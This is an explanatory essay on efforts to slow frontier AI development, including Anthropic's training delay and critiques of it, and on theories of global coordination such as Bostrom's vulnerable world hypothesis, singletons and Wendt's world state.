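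Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

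OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. It suggested limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 reports in *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) that OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its strongest model in September, and said this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

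Suppose the next model would make a company's researchers 5% more productive. If they work without it for six weeks but otherwise carry on as usual, they lose about 5% of 42 days' work, or roughly two days. The loss would be much larger if they stopped all research, or if the new model were far more useful to them.

Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect, because the company loses time with every model. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of 14 days. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the fastest period of progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay AI research automation by about two months and office work automation by three and a half to five months. These estimates come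 from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a company could lose much of its lead in six weeks while the date when the world faces a dangerous system barely changes. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better security and alignment, which were the reasons Anthropic gave for waiting.

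### The case for an international agreement

Lifland welcomes many of Amodei's proposals, but argues that a domestic slowdown isn't enough:

1. People will probably not learn within a year or two how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe.
2. Making the risk very small will therefore take many years of slower development.
3. The American lead over China is much shorter than that.
4. So the United States probably needs an international agreement to gain enough time.

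He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. But Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

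Much of the disagreement is about the first premise. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months, and accepts that democracies can't safely slow down by more than their lead. By his figures, the United States could gain a year or two only if China also slowed down or fell further behind. He wants both a deal and export controls, so he and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time is needed and whether to stop while negotiating.

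Slowing down a technology also helps only if people use the time to make it safer. A delay saves nobody if the safety work is late by just as much. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports a major effort to restrain AI but rejects the idea that safety researchers should give up technical work to campaign for it.

### Who gains from a slowdown led by companies

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favoured the companies. Anthropic's delay partly meets that challenge, but outsiders can't easily tell how much the company gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished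 pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. Laws requiring other companies to adopt Anthropic's practices would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals. Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the delay was announced.

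Karpf's main objection is that Amodei wants people to trust the AI industry to regulate itself. His example is the evaluators embedded in AI companies. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose severe fines. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as company staff doing similar work will be tempted to apply for jobs there. He compares them to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary evaluators, but a weaker one against Amodei, who wants the law to require them.

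A rule can be good even if a company benefits from it. DuPont stood to profit from selling substitutes for the CFCs that the Montreal Protocol restricted, and the ozone layer is recovering. But governments wrote the protocol, and scientists could check its results independently of DuPont.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises Anthropic's strategy more broadly. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which a leading company's safety practices attract staff and customers, and rivals copy those practices. He admits that this works best for the leader and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to be safer, which is a poor trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

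RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's strategy with rough odds. If AI has an 80% chance of turning out well when a careful company leads and 60% when anyone else does, the careful company makes things worse by stopping alone. The reasoning is valid, but any company that thinks it is the most careful can use it. If four companies each think they are the most careful, all four keep going, and at least three are wrong.

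### Public opinion, money and governments

Public unease about AI has put pressure on American politicians. In September 2026 Berkowitz reported that data centres were unpopular, that people were panicking about doom scenarios, and that legislators saw a chance to gain support by cracking down before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a mandatory pause and a ban on the most advanced AI. In this respect, restraint now looks easier than it did in 2022, when Maas considered public aversion to AI weaker than aversion to some technologies that people had abandoned. But alarm is easy to express, and it doesn't show which policy people would choose or how much they would sacrifice for it.

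AI companies have a strong financial reason to keep going. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares. Even a small part of that would be far more than DuPont had at stake in CFCs. Berkowitz thinks too much money is involved for companies simply to stop, but suggests that slowing down might cost them only a little of their enormous gains.

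Governments have mostly agreed on general aims for AI. In November 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where more than two dozen countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration is closer to a statement of principles than to the Montreal Protocol, which set dates and quantities. According to Amodei, a later White House accord on superintelligence called for industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's work with embedded evaluators.

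It is too early to count efforts to hold back AI as a success or a failure. In less than four years, the leaders of several major laboratories have gone from ignoring a call for a pause to asking for a slower pace, and two companies have accepted delays that they say were costly. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves them no choice. But The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses how difficult it will be for all the leading developers to agree on how to slow down, and no government has yet forced them to. Anthropic's delay will last until at least January. If its rivals catch up in that time, the company will have to decide whether to delay its following model too.

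## What would let humanity decide as one

For humanity to choose its technologies, someone has to be able to make the choice and get everyone else to follow it. Anthropic, for example, can delay its own models but can't make its rivals wait, and no government can control how fast the whole world develops AI.

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the present arrangement the semi-anarchic default condition. It has three features:

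1. Limited capacity for preventive policing: states can't reliably stop a person or small group from doing something illegal, even if more than 99% of the population strongly opposes it.
2. Limited capacity for global governance: the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motivations: many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

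Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

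His main example starts with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Suppose instead that anyone could build one from a battery, some metal and some glass. Governments couldn't confiscate all the glass and metal, and they couldn't keep the secret for long because other physicists would rediscover it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people.

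Making people less violent would reduce the risk only slightly. Suppose we know only that it would take between one and a million attackers to devastate civilisation, and we consider each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 attackers are enough is then about 65%, and halving their number lowers it only to 60%.

Bostrom describes other kinds of black ball too, and they call for different remedies.

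| Example | Source of the danger | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nuclear weapons | A few people want mass destruction, and anyone can cause it | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| A safe first strike | The state that attacks first survives, and its enemy doesn't | An authority that can disarm states |
| Much worse global warming | A great many people each gain by doing slight damage | Rules that bind every state |
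| A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Nobody realises that it is dangerous | More caution, or luck |

Deciding together would not remove every danger, because a united humanity might still run the physics experiment. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way. No invention has devastated civilisation yet, which is some evidence for Hanson's view, though people have only been able to destroy a city with one bomb since 1945.

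### A singleton need not be a world state

A singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could solve such coordination problems. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that it would be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

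A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. So could a moral code, if it required its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed the code and could recognise other followers, outsiders would gain by joining, and eventually everyone would join. Bostrom would count the result as a singleton if the code were detailed enough to coordinate world society towards goals. By the same reasoning, a treaty system could qualify if it controlled enough and no state could gain by leaving or defying it. Existing treaties fall far short of this.

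Bostrom also allows for a singleton that forms because all advanced cultures come to share the same values. The EA Forum entry on the concept says that humanity would need to behave roughly like a coherent agent. Shared values alone wouldn't guarantee that, because governments that want the same thing still need a way to divide the work. For example, if every government wanted to cool the planet by one degree, and each sprayed enough particles to do it by itself, the planet would freeze.

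### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because people have organised themselves into larger and larger units. The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes further. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, and could even rely on national armies. He guesses that one will emerge within 100 years, though his argument sets no date:

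1. People want recognition as well as safety. They want others to treat them, and the groups they belong to, as independent and as having rights.
2. Those who lack recognition struggle for it, so no order that denies it to some people is stable in the long run.
3. Because no power stands above states, they can pursue this struggle through war, and their fear of one another leads them to develop ever more destructive weapons.
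4. As war becomes harder to bear, states have more reason to recognise one another and one another's citizens.
5. Recognition is secure only if a common power can enforce it.
6. So the process will end only with a world state that recognises everyone.

Wendt divides the process into five stages, and allows for temporary steps backwards.

| Stage | How states treat one another | Why it doesn't last |
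|---|---|---|
| System of states | As enemies without rights | Conquered peoples revolt, and equals wear each other out |
| Society of states | As sovereign rivals who may fight limited wars | Wars cost more, and citizens don't want to die in them |
| World society | They settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a rogue state |
| Collective security | They defend one another by choice | Any state can leave and rearm |
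| World state | They obey an authority that enforces everyone's rights | Wendt thinks it does last |

Wendt includes recognition because he doesn't think fear of war is enough. The philosopher Gregory Kavka had pointed out that nuclear states can deter one another, which makes their position less desperate than that of individuals without a government. And even if every state would be safer under a common power, each might be too distrustful to submit first.

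Wendt cites as evidence an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with fewer than 200 when he wrote. The number has halved more than eleven times, and would have to halve between seven and eight times more to reach one. But the number rose in the twentieth century as empires broke up. Wendt replies that colonies were fighting for recognition, and that people will join a larger body willingly only once others recognise them. Slovenia fits this well, since it left Yugoslavia in 1991 and joined the European Union in 2004. But if both mergers and break-ups count as progress towards a world state, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

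Wendt calls the move from collective security to a world state "the most difficult step in the argument". A great power can already protect itself and treat other states much as it likes, so it has little to gain from giving up sovereignty. He expects this to change as destructive weapons spread to small states and terrorist groups, until recognising others becomes the safer choice. But a great power could also respond with better defences or limited concessions. Recognition can also last a long time without enforcement. Norway and Sweden separated peacefully in 1905 and have stayed at peace with no common ruler.

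Shannon's (2005) *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project* objects that very little except death is beyond human free will. It argues that Wendt neglects people's power to choose while also relying on it, and that we should ask what conditions would make a world state possible. E-International Relations raises the related problem of path dependence, meaning that chance events can change which institutions grow. Wendt can reply that such events only change the path, but he has to show that every path leads to the same outcome, and his argument about the great powers doesn't show this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government*, Wendt is something of an outlier, and practically nobody in these debates supports a centralised world government with the coercive powers of a state.

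Wendt also speculates that the world system gradually acquires intentions of its own as it approaches a world state, much as Sandberg thinks humanity may become autonomous. But in Wendt's main argument only people and states have aims, so that argument could be right even if civilisation has no goals now.

### Deciding together about one technology

Bostrom argues for institutions that can reliably solve the few problems that could devastate civilisation, even if they can't make states cooperate on anything else. States could therefore try limited joint agency, in which they decide together about only one technology.

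Suppose forty states with advanced laboratories set up a council to regulate research on mirror bacteria. It votes on what to allow, sends inspectors and can penalise states that break the rules. This council could have all five elements of Pettit's account of group agency. Its members knowingly play their parts, authorise it to speak for them, and form its view together by voting. It can make promises to other states. It is flexible if it can extend the rules when somebody finds a new way to make the bacteria. But if every new rule needed every member's consent, a single refusal could leave the council unable to respond.

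The Montreal Protocol lets its members make some decisions as one. If they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the richer and most of the poorer countries can speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers. The decision also binds the countries that voted against it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because the change binds only the countries that ratify it.

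A body with one aim can overlook others. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. Governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons too, but only in 2016.

With limited joint agency, states would form an agent, but humanity as a whole would still lack a general procedure for making decisions. Limited joint agency also works only if people identify the dangerous technology in time. Bostrom points out that international agreements can take decades, while instructions for a dangerous discovery could spread online within days.

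### Finding out what people want

A council could be very good at carrying out decisions that most of the world opposed. To find out what people want, *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring the "will of humanity". It defines a person's will as their considered judgements about all possible futures, which determine what they voluntarily do. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's wills. We can picture it as a table with a row for each of the eight billion people alive.

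They want to make this information freely available, build deliberation into powerful institutions, and align the most powerful AI systems with the result. For decisions that affect only one area, they would usually consult only the people there.

This definition doesn't assume that humanity is an agent, since any collection of people has a set of wills. For the same reason, it doesn't produce a decision. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that they need a rule for combining the rows, but they don't endorse one. Any rule will have drawbacks of the kind Arrow's theorem describes. Many of the entries would also be blank, because most people have never considered, say, mirror bacteria. Someone has to explain the subject first, and the explanation may influence their answers.

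Some large deliberations have already taken place. In December 2022 Meta and researchers at Stanford brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind reported in the journal *Science* that they had used AI to draft statements that small groups in Britain might agree on. Participants preferred the AI's statements to ones written by human mediators 56% of the time.

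A truly random sample of 6,000 people would usually show the share of the world that holds an opinion to within about 1.3 percentage points, so it isn't necessary to question all eight billion. A bigger obstacle is giving the people sampled the authority to decide. Meta chose the topic and could ignore the answers, and the British groups weren't deciding policy. A world assembly would help humanity act only if governments had agreed to carry out its conclusions, including those they disliked.

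### When one mistake affects everyone

In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile, doctors in countries that had approved the drug discovered that it caused severe birth defects. A single world regulator might have protected everyone, or might have approved thalidomide everywhere.

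Suppose ten regulators each oversee a tenth of the world, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful drug. The chance that the whole world gets the drug is one in ten billion, compared with one in ten if a single regulator decides for everyone. But if approval releases a contagious virus, one regulator's mistake can endanger everyone, so having ten separate regulators makes a disaster more likely. This is known as the unilateralist's curse. Central control therefore makes most sense for technologies whose harm spreads across borders.

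Bostrom warns that with a singleton "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, others can overtake it, its people can emigrate and reformers can point to a more successful neighbour. A singleton might preserve some of these checks by letting its regions experiment, but it could also stop the experiments.

The economist Bryan Caplan develops this worry in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a 2008 chapter. He argues that totalitarian rulers have lost confidence partly because they could see freer countries doing better, and a world government would remove that comparison. He guesses there is a 0.1% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand if the number of countries doesn't fall, but a 25% chance if it falls to one.

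Immanuel Kant feared that laws would lose their force as a government extended its reach, and that a "soulless despotism" would eventually collapse into anarchy. Some scholars think he objected only to creating a world state by force, but *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* disputes this, since Kant accepted that ordinary states usually began with violence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that only a revolution could unite Europe's states, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the union would prevent for ages.

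Policing could be oppressive even without a world government. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, AI watches the recordings, and officers intervene if something looks suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He isn't recommending it, and says he has not weighed all the arguments for and against such control.

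### The risks of staying divided

Bostrom doubts that the world can safely wait for a clear danger before it builds stronger institutions. During the Cold War everybody knew that nuclear weapons could destroy them, and the superpowers still achieved only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of these weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. He also argues that a surveillance system built carefully in calm times could prevent a harsher one built in a panic. The carefully built system could require permission from several independent parties before it operated, though he admits it is uncertain how well such safeguards would work in practice.

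Wendt replies to the fear of tyranny by pointing out that sovereign states already use violence against foreigners without being accountable to them. An Afghan villager could not vote out the American government that bombed her village. Koenig-Archibugi likewise argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government may be more desirable than people think. But under a lasting world tyranny, people might not be able to hope, as the villager could, that the violence would end or that another government would help them.

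Caplan's figures give a rough idea of how dangerous a divided world would have to be to justify the risk of uniting it. Suppose that a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the devastation of civilisation, and that a world government would eliminate the risk of devastation. The risks would be about equal if a divided world had a one in 3,500 chance of devastation each year, or roughly 25% over a thousand years. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers were more likely than not to fight a nuclear war during the Cold War, which implies a much higher yearly risk, but other scholars think the risk was always very low.

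Acting jointly in limited ways could reduce some of the danger without putting everything under one authority. How intrusive enforcement would have to be depends on the technology. As long as training the most capable AI requires huge data centres, inspectors enforcing a limit on training can focus on those buildings and the chips inside them. If people could one day do the same training on a home computer, enforcing that limit might require watching what everyone did at home.
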